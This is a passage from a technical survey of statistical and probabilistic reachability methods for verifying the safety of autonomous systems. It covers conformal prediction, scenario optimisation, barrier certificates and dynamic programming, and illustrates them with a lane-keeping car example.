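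| Use parameters | A few numbers that describe the behaviour, and their ranges | Every combination of values in the ranges | Road users do something that no parameter describes | Variation without a parameter, such as a command that arrives one step late |
| Bound the noise | Limits that the noise never exceeds | Every noise sequence within the limits | The real noise exceeds the limits | Rare deviations larger than any the analyst allowed for |
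| Give a distribution | How likely each value is, and how successive values are related | A stated share of runs, or of states at one time | Errors persist over time, or large errors are more common than assumed | Variation whose distribution changes with the load on the computer |

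## Computing reachable sets from random simulation runs

If the starting state and the noise both have a probability distribution, every simulation run is a random draw, and statistics can replace the discrepancy function. The simplest method is the held-out test, which counts how many new runs leave a fixed set. If none does, we can say with 95% confidence that the probability of a run leaving the set is at most 5% after 59 runs, 1% after 299 and 0.1% after 2,995. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables or the length of each run, because the test only records whether each run stayed inside the set.

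If the set is too small, the analyst has to enlarge it and test it again on new simulation runs. Conformal prediction avoids this second round by using the first runs to choose the size of the set.

### Conformal prediction step by step

The analyst first chooses a shape that can grow, such as a band around the lane centre. The score of a run is the size the shape needs in order to contain that run. For the lane-keeping car, the procedure is:

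1. Simulate N runs, each with a newly drawn start and newly drawn noise.
2. Give each run a score, here its largest distance from the lane centre at any step.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable miss rate. The band that extends this far to each side is the probabilistic reachable set.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the band extends to the 95th score. This works because a new run's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a joint ranking with the original 99. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it is no larger than the 95th of the original scores. This holds for any noise distribution, including the car's unbounded noise.

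The method requires the 100 runs to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs with the same distribution of starts and noise meet this condition, but the 99 steps of a single run do not, because successive offsets are correlated and the early ones depend on the start. Runs that the analyst has already used to fit the shape also fail the condition, because the fit makes their scores smaller than those of new runs. The runs that set the size, called calibration runs, must therefore be separate from the training runs.

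### Average coverage and the coverage of one set

The 95% coverage is an average over random draws of both the calibration runs and the new run. But an analyst normally calibrates once, and that band has a fixed coverage, which may be higher or lower than 95%. Dietrich and colleagues give the distribution of this coverage. For 99 calibration runs, it is a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5, which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The chance that a band covers less than 95% of runs is 44.5%.

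The remedy is to take a higher score. Call a run extreme if its score is among the highest 5% of all possible scores. The (k + 1)-th largest calibration score is too low only if at most k of the calibration runs are extreme. The analyst therefore picks the largest k for which

P(at most k extreme runs among N) ≤ δ

With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, this gives k = 1, so the band extends to the 98th-smallest score (the second-largest) instead of the 95th. The resulting PAC guarantee applies to the specific band the analyst computed. It requires at least 59 runs, while the average guarantee requires only 19.

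*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* tested both rules by repeating the calibration 1,000 times with 100 runs each. Coverage fell below 95% in 44.2% of calibrations with the usual rank and in 3.7% with the higher one. The higher rank made the final set 27% larger by volume, which is about 5% in each direction because the system had five state variables. The extra volume was 39% with 59 runs and 3% with 5,000.

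For a safety case, the higher rank seems clearly worth using despite this drawback, because the coverage stated with the usual rank is about as likely to be false as true.

### Covering whole runs

Scoring each step separately takes many more runs than giving each run a single score. To cover a run of 50 steps with a total miss rate of 5%, an analyst can allow each step a miss rate of 0.05/50 = 0.001, because the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances of a miss at each step. The score at position (N + 1) × 0.999, rounded up, then exists only if there are at least 999 runs. With one score per run, as in the procedure for the lane-keeping car, 19 runs are enough for the same average guarantee.

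Using a single score instead of splitting the risk mainly reduces the number of runs needed and hardly changes the width of the band. If the lane-keeping car starts at the lane centre and runs are plentiful, the band extends about 0.53 m to each side at late steps with a single score, compared with 0.55 m when the risk is split.

A run may contain positions, speeds and angles, so their errors need a common scale before the largest can be taken. A single quantity can also need scaling, because its spread can change over time. The lane-keeping car's offset has a standard deviation of 0.1 m after one step from the centre and 0.167 m later on, so a band of constant width is needlessly wide at the start. The usual solution is to divide each error by its typical size at that step, which has to come from the training runs.

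### Learning a model and calibrating its errors

A fixed band suits a car that always returns to the lane centre. For a vehicle that goes to different places from different starts, it's better to predict each run and calibrate the prediction errors. Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, do this in four steps:

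1. Train a neural network, called a surrogate, to predict the run from its starting state.
2. Use a verification tool for neural networks to compute a set that contains the network's predictions for every start in the initial set.
3. Simulate new runs, compare them with the predictions, and use conformal prediction to bound the error in each state variable at each step.
4. Enlarge the set by these bounds.

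The surrogate is deterministic even though the system is stochastic, so the computed set stays the same from one query to the next, whereas NeuReach's would change. A badly trained surrogate has large errors, which widen the set, but the guarantee still holds.

One test case is a car with adaptive cruise control following another car. The model has six state variables and normally distributed noise, and each run has 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. Training took two hours, simulating the 40,000 calibration runs took 122 seconds, and computing the final set took about 10 seconds. The simulator was only a small set of equations. A driving simulator that needs 20 seconds per run would take more than nine days for 40,000 runs.

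The method needs so many runs because it divides the allowed miss rate among all the errors it bounds. The cruise-control example has 6 × 50 = 300 errors, so with a total miss rate of 1%, each error is allowed a 1 in 30,000 chance of exceeding its bound. This takes at least 29,999 runs. A drone example with twelve state variables has 600 errors and needs 59,999 runs, but Hashemi and colleagues again used 40,000. By the rank rule in their theorem, that many runs can support a coverage of at most 98.5%, not the stated 99%.

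They also applied the method to a noise-free system with seven state variables, to compare the result with that of a tool that uses the system's equations. The procedure is the same for a deterministic simulator, except that the starting state is the only source of randomness.

#### One score and a better-fitting box

A successor, *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), replaces the separate bounds with one score per run, the largest scaled error. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) improves the shape of the enlargement. The earlier methods add a box centred on zero error with sides parallel to the axes, which wastes space if errors in different state variables are correlated. For example, if two errors have equal spread and a correlation of 0.95, their values form a thin diagonal cloud, and a box rotated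 to align with the cloud has less than a third of the area of an upright one.

*PCA-DDReach* finds the right directions using principal component analysis, a standard method for identifying the directions in which data vary most. It also centres the box on the average error, which corrects for a surrogate that is consistently off to one side. It trains a small network for each part of the run instead of one large network. Each small network predicts directly from the starting state, so errors don't build up from one prediction to the next.

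In the longest drone example, the set covers twelve state variables over 4,501 time steps, which gives 54,012 errors to bound. *PCA-DDReach* reports a coverage of 99.99% from 20,000 calibration runs. Dividing the allowed 0.01% risk among all the errors would have taken about 540 million runs. But the 99.99% is again an average over calibrations. Even if the largest of the 20,000 scores sets the bound, there is a 13.5% chance that the true coverage is lower than 99.99%. Reaching 95% confidence in that coverage takes 29,956 runs.

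#### A linear model with a PAC guarantee

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* uses a simpler surrogate, a linear model fitted by least squares. The model predicts each calibration run from that run's initial state and control inputs, and the run's score is its largest scaled prediction error. The reachable set at each step is the model's prediction for the whole initial set and all allowed inputs, enlarged by an error box. Because the method uses the higher rank, the guarantee applies to the computed set and covers the whole run.

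The main experiment used 100 training runs and 100 calibration runs of a linear system with five state variables over five steps. The study compared its method with one that receives the true noise limits and encloses every model consistent with the data. The second method's sets were 2.6 times as large on average when the noise pushed all five variables by the same amount. They were 47 million times as large when the noise in each variable was independent, because the uncertainty about the model multiplied at every step. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the larger sets contain every possible run and the smaller ones only have to contain 95% of them, but a set millions of times too large is of little use in proving safety.

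For nonlinear systems, the method fits a separate linear model for each time step. In a test with two state variables, using a single model for all steps instead made the final reachable set 2.8 times as large.

### Fitting the shape and certifying it with the same runs

Held-out tests and conformal prediction use some runs to fit the set and others to certify it. This is wasteful if each run is expensive. The scenario approach, which also supplied the exact sample size for DryVR's straight-line fit, does both with the same runs. The analyst chooses a family of sets, such as all ellipsoids, and finds the smallest member that contains all N runs. If the optimisation problem is convex and has d free parameters, the miss rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

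P(at most d − 1 successes in N tries) ≤ δ

where each try succeeds with probability ε. A fixed band whose half-width is the only choice has d = 1, which gives the familiar 59 runs for ε = δ = 0.05. An interval with two free ends has d = 2 and needs 93. An ellipsoid in twelve dimensions has 90 free parameters and needs about 2,100.

The smallest set that contains every run may be large because of one or two outliers. The analyst can discard k runs to shrink it, at the cost of a stricter condition:

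C × P(at most k + d − 1 successes in N tries) ≤ δ

where C is the number of ways to choose k items from k + d − 1. With only one free parameter, C is 1 and the condition is the same as the rank rule for PAC conformal prediction. The two methods then give the same set. For general ellipsoids the penalty C can be large, so discarding runs soon becomes costly.

#### Christoffel functions

Ellipsoids fit badly if the reachable set is curved or has a hole. Christoffel functions give more flexible shapes. For a state x, let v(x) be the list of all products of the state variables up to a chosen degree. With two variables and degree 2, for example, the list is 1, x1, x2, x1², x1x2 and x2². Let M be the average of v(z)v(z)ᵀ over the sampled states z. The function

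q(x) = v(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ v(x)

is the inverse Christoffel function. It is small where samples are dense and grows quickly away from them. The estimated reachable set contains all states where q(x) is at most a certain cut-off, for which the simplest choice is the largest value of q at any sample. For the lane-keeping car and degree 1, q is 1 plus the squared distance from the average offset, measured in standard deviations, so the set is an ordinary interval. Higher degrees allow bent and hollow sets.

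At degree 10, the list v(x) grows from 66 terms for two state variables to 8,008 for six. M is invertible only if there are at least as many samples as terms, so six variables require at least 8,008 samples.

Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi, in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* (2023), combine such sets with conformal prediction, using q as the score. For a stochastic system, they aim to approximate the support of the final states, roughly the smallest closed set that contains them with certainty. With normally distributed noise, the support is the whole state space, so only the coverage guarantee is useful in practice.

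#### Pick-to-Learn

Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a way to certify almost any fitting method without holding runs back for a test. Their algorithm starts from a rough set and finds the run furthest outside it, as measured by a function such as q. It adds this run to the training data, refits the set and repeats until all the remaining runs are inside. The runs it never picks act as a kind of test. The fewer runs it picks, the lower the bound on the miss rate.

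With k picked runs out of N, the bound is the value of ε between k/N and 1 that solves

(δ/N) × Σ [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] (1 − ε)^−(N − m) = 1

where the sum goes from m = k to N − 1 and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. In the best case, the rough set already contains all the runs, so k is zero. A bound of 5% with 95% confidence then takes 88 runs, compared with 59 for a held-out test. The extra 29 are the price of letting the algorithm look at the runs before it decides which ones to use.

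Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn, conformal prediction and a held-out test on the Duffing oscillator, a periodically driven system whose motion can be chaotic. Each method received 2,000 final states, used Christoffel functions of degree 10 and had to meet the same bound on the miss rate (3.4% on average) with 99% confidence. The typical set had an area of 0.36 for Pick-to-Learn and 0.41 for the other two methods. Those two had a small advantage because the researchers could try nine ways of splitting the data and keep the best, which strictly speaking lowers the confidence of those two bounds to 91%.

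A set that is about 12% smaller can turn an inconclusive safety check into a proof, but only if the original set overlapped the unsafe region slightly. Pick-to-Learn also must refit the set every time it adds a run, which is quick for a Christoffel function but slow for a large neural network.

### How many runs each method needs

Dietrich and colleagues compared held-out tests, conformal prediction and the scenario approach on the same oscillator, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. They started from an ellipse fitted to 1,500 runs. With 1,500 new runs, the held-out test bounded the ellipse's miss rate at 2.26% on average, and conformal prediction bounded it at 2.80%. With 15,000 new runs, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%. Conformal prediction gave looser bounds because Dietrich and colleagues chose its rank after counting the violations, so they had to divide the permitted failure probability by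 the number of possible counts. An analyst who fixes the rank in advance does not need this correction.

The difference from the scenario approach was larger. With 1,047 runs and a target coverage of 95%, the usual conformal rank leaves 51 runs outside the set, while the scenario approach discarded 6. Conformal prediction therefore gave a smaller ellipse, but its coverage is 95% only on average and may be as low as 90%. With 72,347 runs, the two ellipses were almost identical. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction needs more data for a PAC guarantee. This is true of the usual rank, but with the higher rank it needs no extra data, because the rule is then the scenario rule for one free parameter.

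They recommend the held-out test for tight bounds with few assumptions, and the scenario approach for fitting and certifying a set together. They see conformal prediction mainly as a way to refine a poor set. An earlier paper, *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025), combines the scenario approach with the held-out test. The table gives the fewest runs needed for 95% coverage, with 95% confidence except where stated.

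| Method | What the analyst fixes in advance | Fewest runs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | The whole set | 59, plus those for fitting | Runs are cheap, or the set comes from another method |
| Conformal prediction, usual rank | The shape and the rank | 19, plus those for fitting | An average guarantee is enough |
| Conformal prediction, higher rank | The shape and the rank | 59, plus those for fitting | The shape is good but its size is unknown |
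| Scenario approach | The family of sets | 93 for an interval, about 2,100 for a twelve-dimensional ellipsoid | Runs are expensive and a simple shape will do |
| Pick-to-Learn | The fitting method | 88, and more for every run it picks | Runs are expensive and the shape is complicated |

With fewer than 59 runs, none of these methods can give the 95% guarantee with 95% confidence. With about one hundred to a few thousand runs, the number a method holds back matters. With tens of thousands, the sets differ little in size, and the held-out test is attractive because it is the easiest to check.

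All these methods limit the probability that a run ends outside the estimated set, but not how far outside it ends. The simplest estimate of the reachable set is the convex hull of the final states, the smallest set without dents or holes that contains them all. Lew and Pavone, in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020), use this hull and also choose new starts to push it outwards. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* tested their way of choosing starts on simulated robot arms without noise. The distance error shrank slowly as the number of runs grew. At the measured rates, halving the error with random starts takes about 12 times as many runs for an arm with four state variables and 65 times as many for one with eight. With deliberately chosen starts, the factors are 7 and 23. Choosing starts deliberately also breaks the exchangeability that a conformal guarantee needs, so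 the analyst has to draw the calibration runs separately.

### Guarantees for a particular start

A more serious objection is that the coverage is still an average over starting states, which can hide a bad start such as the depot exit. The direct solution is to calibrate each start separately. With 100 possible starts, 59 runs per start make 5,900 in total, but the 95% confidence then applies to each start individually. For 95% confidence in all 100 results together, each start needs 149 runs, or 14,900 in total. If the starts form a continuous range, the analyst can divide it into cells and calibrate each one, but the guarantee is still an average within each cell, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

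The analyst can use fewer runs by choosing a score whose distribution doesn't depend on the start. If the lane-keeping car starts at offset e[0], its predicted offset after k steps without noise is 0.8^k e[0]. The difference between the actual offset and this prediction contains only noise, which has the same distribution from every start. The analyst can therefore calibrate on 59 runs from the lane centre and apply the result to each start individually.

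*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* proves a general version of the guarantee for linear systems. If the fitted model's error adds at most ρ to the scaled prediction error, raising the threshold by 2ρ makes the guarantee valid for every distribution of starting points in the initial set, even one in which every run begins at the same point. The control inputs may also change within their allowed range.

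The experiments support this. The table compares the method with two others that score state positions directly, one by distance from the predicted set and the other by place in a simple box. It shows the percentage of test runs that stayed inside the sets throughout, with a target of 95%. All three methods were calibrated on random starts and inputs.

| Test runs | Prediction error as score | Distance from predicted set | Simple box |
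|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in calibration | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Starts at the corners of the initial set | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Inputs from a feedback controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| One extreme start with a constant extreme input | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

The last row is closest to the depot problem, because only the noise varies between runs. Both position-based methods had passed a test on the original distribution, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the weakness. The drawback of the robust score is that its final sets had about six times the volume of those from the other methods, or were around 1.4 times as large in each of the five directions.

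This result has two limits. First, ρ depends on the true system, which the analyst doesn't know, and the paper leaves estimating it from data to future work. Second, the proof assumes that the noise has the same distribution everywhere. A camera with a poor view at the depot exit violates this assumption, and errors calibrated elsewhere would be too small for runs that start there. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) handles perception errors by letting the conformal bound depend on the state.

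The surrogate methods of Hashemi and colleagues also use prediction errors as scores, so they may have some of the same protection. But their systems are nonlinear, and a neural network can be accurate in one part of the initial set and poor in another. An analyst can easily check for this by plotting the calibration scores against the starting states. If the scores are clearly higher in one region, the analyst should calibrate that region separately, with new runs.

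## Proving bounds for systems with random dynamics

Sampling-based sets require almost no knowledge of the system, but it takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a bound of 0.1% on the failure probability, and the guarantee usually holds only on average over starting states. An analyst who knows something about the motion and the noise can prove bounds that hold for every starting state. Some of these bounds also cover far rarer failures with little extra effort.

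### Separating the noise from the motion

The lane-keeping car's offset is its noise-free offset plus a deviation caused by the noise. This deviation starts at zero and accumulates the noise, and its standard deviation levels off at 0.167 m. The analyst can bound each part separately and add the bounds.

Suppose the car starts within 0.1 m of the lane centre and must have at most a 0.001 probability of leaving the lane over 50 steps. Splitting this risk equally allows each step a probability of 0.001/50 = 0.00002. A normally distributed value lies more than 4.26 standard deviations from its mean with that probability. At late steps, the standard deviation is 0.167 m, so the bound on the random deviation is 4.26 × 0.167 = 0.71 m. By then, the noise-free offset has almost vanished. The sum of the bounds on the offset and the deviation peaks at about 0.72 m, around the ninth step.

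The car therefore has at least a 99.9% probability of staying within 0.72 m of the lane centre for all 50 steps, inside the limit of 0.85 m. The worst-case treatment of the same noise allowed offsets of up to 2.1 m. The new bound holds from every start in the range. It is also conservative, since the car's chances of being outside the lane at each step add up to less than 2 in 100,000.

Liu and colleagues extend this split to nonlinear systems in which each step adds random noise to a deterministic motion. They take any set that contains the noise-free reachable set and enlarge it by a radius r that the noisy state's deviation from the noise-free one rarely exceeds. In *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024) instead shrink the safe set by r and check that every noise-free run stays inside what remains. They call this "set erosion". For the lane-keeping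 car, erosion leaves a strip of 0.85 − 0.71 = 0.14 m on each side of the lane centre at late steps.

#### Assumptions and formula

The theorem has two main assumptions:

1. One noise-free step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, if both receive the same input.
2. The noise has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any bounded noise with mean zero qualifies for some σ.

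For T steps, n state variables and a total failure probability of δ, the radius at step t is

r = σ √((1 − L^(2t)) / (1 − L²)) × √(ε1 n + ε2 ln(T/δ))

where ε1 and ε2 are constants, equal to 2 ln 2 and 2 when n = 1. The first square root describes how the noise builds up. Multiplied by σ, it gives the familiar 0.167 m for the lane-keeping car at late steps. The second square root is 4.80 and takes the place of 4.26. It is larger because it has to cover every kind of sub-Gaussian noise. The radius is then 0.80 m, and the car stays within 0.81 m of the lane centre, so the proof still succeeds.

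Older methods bound the average squared deviation, as Pham and colleagues did for the gap between two runs. These methods then apply Markov's inequality, which limits the probability of a deviation above r to that average divided by r². The table shows the resulting radius for the lane-keeping car at late steps.

| Total failure probability | Steps | From the average squared deviation | From the formula above | With normally distributed noise |
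|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 3.7 m | 0.62 m | 0.52 m |
| 0.001 | 50 | 37 m | 0.80 m | 0.71 m |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 167 m | 0.90 m | 0.82 m |
| 0.000001 | 50 | 1,179 m | 1.01 m | 0.94 m |

With the older method, r grows in proportion to √(T/δ), so a failure probability δ that is a thousand times smaller makes r about 32 times as large. In the new formula, T and δ appear only inside a logarithm, and the same change adds about 0.2 m to r.

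The formula depends much more on L. If L were 1.1 instead of 0.8, the radius after 50 steps would be about 123 m. L has to hold for every pair of states, so one region where runs separate quickly can make the bound too loose to be useful everywhere.

*Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* also compares the formula with a worst-case method. For the lane-keeping car, the worst-case method gives a radius of 2.4 m, three times the radius from the formula. For a system with L = 0.99, the worst-case radius would be about 14 times the formula's on long runs.

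#### Using the bound

The deviation starts at zero, so the analyst can erode the safe set less at early steps. With the step-by-step radius for normally distributed noise, the proof covers every start within 0.46 m of the lane centre. If the analyst used the largest radius at every step, it would cover only starts within 0.14 m.

The theorem also allows inputs that are bounded but have no known distribution. Suppose the camera's mounting adds a fixed error of up to 0.1 m to the lane-keeping car's random perception errors. The noise-free offset can then remain at 0.1 m instead of shrinking to zero. Adding the 0.71 m for noise gives a total of 0.81 m, and the car is still provably safe.

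In the paper's main test, a simulated vehicle with three state variables had to pass three obstacles. A bounded disturbance affected its turning rate, and random noise affected its position and heading. To prove a failure probability of at most 0.01%, Liu, Jafarpour and Chen enlarged the obstacles and gave the noise-free problem to FOSSIL, a tool for deterministic safety proofs, which found a valid proof. They also simulated 20,000 random runs, all of which avoided the obstacles. Those runs alone would show only that the failure probability is below about 0.015%, with 95% confidence.

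Any deterministic method can handle the noise-free part. DryVR could do it with a black-box simulator if the user can switch off all the noise. But a black-box simulator is not enough to prove the radius, because no finite number of runs can establish L or σ with certainty. Thresholds in driving software can also rule out a finite L, and perception errors may not act as additive zero-mean noise after a nonlinear controller processes them.

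### Whole runs in continuous time

Adding up the risk of each step does not work in continuous time, where a run has infinitely many moments. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (Jafarpour, Liu and Chen, 2024) first developed the split for continuous time, but its bound applies only to one chosen moment. The paper replaces L with a rate c, so that the distance between noise-free runs grows at most like exp(ct). If c is negative, the runs converge and the system is called contracting.

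Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, bound the whole run at once. Their proof uses a function of the deviation that grows exponentially with its size. They show that noise can increase the average of this function only at a limited rate, and a standard inequality for random processes then limits the chance that it ever becomes large. If c is zero, the radius for the whole run is no larger than their earlier radius for its final moment alone:

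r = σ √(T (ε1 n + ε2 ln(1/δ)))

Here σ limits the intensity of the continuous noise and T is the duration. For contracting systems, the same argument gives a tube that is far too wide at early times. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen therefore divide the run into short windows, using the single-moment bound at the ends of each window and the whole-run bound inside it. In one of their examples, with c = −0.5 and T = 10, this reduces the dominant factor from 148 to about 3.

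A tighter radius can make an unusable controller usable. One published controller for a chain of three masses, springs and dampers plans ahead within an eroded safe set. With the original radius, it found no permitted plan for any failure probability below 4%. With the tighter radius, it worked at 0.2%, and all 3,000 simulated runs met the safety limits.

These results assume one contraction rate for the whole run. *Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lets both the rate and the distance measure change over time. This suits a vehicle that follows a planned path, because its controller may correct errors more strongly in some places than in others. For a simplified model of a vertical take-off aircraft, the largest radius over a 2.5-second flight was 0.54 at 99.99% probability, compared with more than 10 for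 the older method based on the average squared deviation. The aircraft hit no obstacles in 10,000 simulated flights.

However, Liu, Ma and colleagues estimated the contraction rate by sampling, so the 99.99% doesn't account for the risk that runs converge more slowly in a state the sample missed.

### Supermartingale and barrier certificates

Another way to bound the failure probability is to find a function B that gives each state a danger score. It has to meet three conditions:

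1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 everywhere in the unsafe set.
3. From any state outside the unsafe set, the average of B after the next step is no higher than B now.

Let B be a nonnegative function of the system's state that is at least 1 everywhere in the unsafe set. If the expected next value of B never exceeds its current value, then the values of B over time form a supermartingale, and B is called a supermartingale certificate or barrier certificate. The probability of ever reaching the unsafe set from a start state x0 is then at most B(x0).

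To prove the bound, we stop each run as soon as it enters the unsafe set. The average of B over all runs then never rises above its starting value, B(x0). If a share p of the runs has entered the unsafe set, those runs contribute at least p × 1 to the average and the others contribute at least zero, so p cannot exceed B(x0). *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the bound as the largest danger score in the initial set divided by the smallest in the unsafe set.

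Because its noise is unbounded, the lane-keeping car will certainly leave the lane eventually, so no certificate of this kind can give a bound below 1. The usual remedy is to limit the time to T steps and let the average of B rise by up to c per step. The probability of reaching the unsafe set in that time is then at most B(x0) + cT. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes this version, the c-martingale, as the basis of most existing work on certificates for stochastic systems.

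The bound depends heavily on the choice of B. For the lane-keeping car, a natural first choice is B = (e/0.85)², which reaches 1 at the lane limit. Its average rises by at most 0.0138 per step, so for a start within 0.1 m of the lane centre, the chance of leaving the lane in 50 steps is at most 0.0138 + 50 × 0.0138, or 71%. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful. A steeper function, B = cosh(17e)/cosh(17 × 0.85), stays close to zero over most of the lane. Its average rises by at most 0.00006 per step, which lowers the bound to 0.3%. This is still above the 0.1% target, which the split into motion and noise met.

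#### Neural certificates

Finding a good B is difficult for systems with many variables. Traditional symbolic methods search only among linear functions or polynomials. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, train a neural network to serve as B:

1. Train the network on sampled states to meet the conditions and make the probability bound as small as possible.
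2. Ask a solver for logical and arithmetic formulas whether any state at all violates the conditions.
3. If the solver finds such a state, add it to the samples and train again. Otherwise, the certificate is valid.

Abate, Edwards and colleagues compared two versions with a symbolic method for linear certificates. The version that uses the system's equations during training gave smaller or similar probability bounds on all the existing benchmarks. The version that trains only on sampled states matched the symbolic method on more than half of those benchmarks. Both versions also handled systems that purely symbolic methods could not handle.

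A black-box simulator could supply the samples for the second version, but the solver's check requires a formula for the average of B after one step, which depends on equations for both the motion and the noise. Without the check, the network might violate the conditions between the sampled states. An analyst could instead test the network on fresh runs, but would then have only a statistical guarantee.

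*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) develops new conditions for safety over a limited time. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) drops the assumption that the noise distribution is known, but its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

### Dynamic programming for hybrid systems

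If the analyst knows the motion and the noise exactly, dynamic programming can compute the safety probability itself instead of a bound. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) applies this method to systems that combine continuous quantities with separate modes, such as a car that switches between cruising and braking. The paper's example is a building with one heater per room, in which only one heater can run at a time. The room temperatures change randomly, and a command to switch heaters may take effect late or fail.

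The calculation works backwards from the last step, N. Let V[k](s) be the probability of staying safe from step k to the end, starting from state s:

- V[N](s) is 1 if s is safe and 0 if it is not.
- For earlier steps, V[k](s) is the average of V[k+1] over all possible next states if s is safe, and 0 if it is not.

For the lane-keeping car, V is 1 everywhere in the lane at the last step. One step earlier, it is 98.2% at an offset of 0.8 m, because the noise has a 1.8% chance of pushing the car over the limit, and 99.99% at 0.6 m. After N rounds, V[0] gives the probability of completing the run safely from each starting point.

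Each starting state has its own value, so bad ones are not hidden by averaging over all of them. The analyst can also use the method to design a controller. Choosing the input that maximises the average value at each step gives the policy with the highest probability of staying safe, as long as such a maximum exists.

#### Why the cost explodes

A computer cannot store V for infinitely many states, so the usual approach is to divide the state space into cells. With 20 cells per variable, eight variables give 25.6 billion cells. The method also requires the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell.

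Another difficulty is that states in the same cell can have different transition probabilities. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes one solution, which is to store a lower and an upper limit for each probability, giving an interval Markov decision process. The backward calculation then uses the worst probabilities within these limits, so it gives a lower bound on the probability of success.

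In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues reduce the storage by treating each state variable separately. They store the probability that each variable lands in a given interval and multiply these probabilities when needed. This works only if the noise is independent across variables. The table applies their formulas to a grid with 20 cells per variable and one possible control action.

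| State variables | Stored numbers, all variables together | Stored numbers, each variable separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 320,000 | 32,000 |
| 4 | 51 billion | 26 million |
| 8 | 1.3 billion trillion | 8.2 trillion |

Describing just two cars takes eight variables, since each car has a two-dimensional position, a heading and a speed. Even the smaller figure is impractical for a system of this size. For larger systems, the main advantage of certificates and of the split into motion and noise is that neither needs a grid.

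#### Learning the probabilities from transitions

The original form of dynamic programming requires the equations of motion and the noise distribution. Nazeri and colleagues drop both requirements and estimate the probability bounds from recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an input and the next state. A simulator can supply these transitions if it can start from any state.

1. Collect the transitions that start in a given cell.
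2. For each one, work out where the other states in the cell could have gone with the same noise, using a known limit on how fast the motion separates them.
3. Count how often this whole range lies inside a target interval, and how often it overlaps the interval.
4. Turn the two counts into a lower and an upper limit on the probability, with a correction for the finite number of samples.

Suppose a cell for the lane-keeping car is 0.05 m wide, and a transition from the middle of the cell ends at 0.32 m. Every other state in the cell is at most 0.025 m from the middle, and one step shrinks the distance between states by a fifth. With the same noise, they would all have ended within 0.02 m of that point, between 0.30 and 0.34 m. This range lies inside a target interval from 0.30 to 0.35 m, so the transition counts in full towards that interval.

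All the limits hold at the same time with a confidence the user chooses, so the resulting safety probability is valid for every starting state with that confidence. In tests on five systems with up to four state variables, the method raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points and used up to 23 times less memory than a method that stores all the variables together.

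A black-box simulator is not quite enough, because the analyst also has to know how fast two states can move apart under the same noise. The independence assumption can fail too. A gust of wind that pushes a car sideways may also turn it, which would make the noise in position and heading correlated. Adding more samples would not correct a wrong separation rate or a false independence assumption.

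Published results also give an analyst little basis for choosing among the available tools. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which covers a friendly competition for verifying stochastic models, introduced simplified benchmarks because some of the tools had not been directly comparable before.

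## Bounding perception error with sets

Bounds for random noise are hard to apply to a camera, because its errors may follow no known distribution and no equation links the image to the state. A common solution is to leave the image out of the proof. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) treats the camera and the perception module together as a "virtual sensor" and learns a bound on its errors. In the simplest form, the sensor's reading is

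y = g(x) + v

where x is the true state, g(x) is the quantity the controller needs, such as the distance to the car ahead, and v is the perception error. The proof then needs only g and a limit on v. The lane-keeping car already has this form, with g(x) equal to its offset.

Suppose the car's disturbance d never exceeds 0.05 m per step and its perception error never exceeds 0.5 m. If the offset is at most 0.75 m, the next one is at most 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.75 m. A car that starts within 0.75 m of the lane centre therefore stays there, inside the 0.85 m limit.

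The error bound only has to hold within that band, which helps because no perception module works everywhere. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) uses the same reasoning to design a controller. The learned error bound is valid only in a limited region, so the design includes a condition that keeps the system there.

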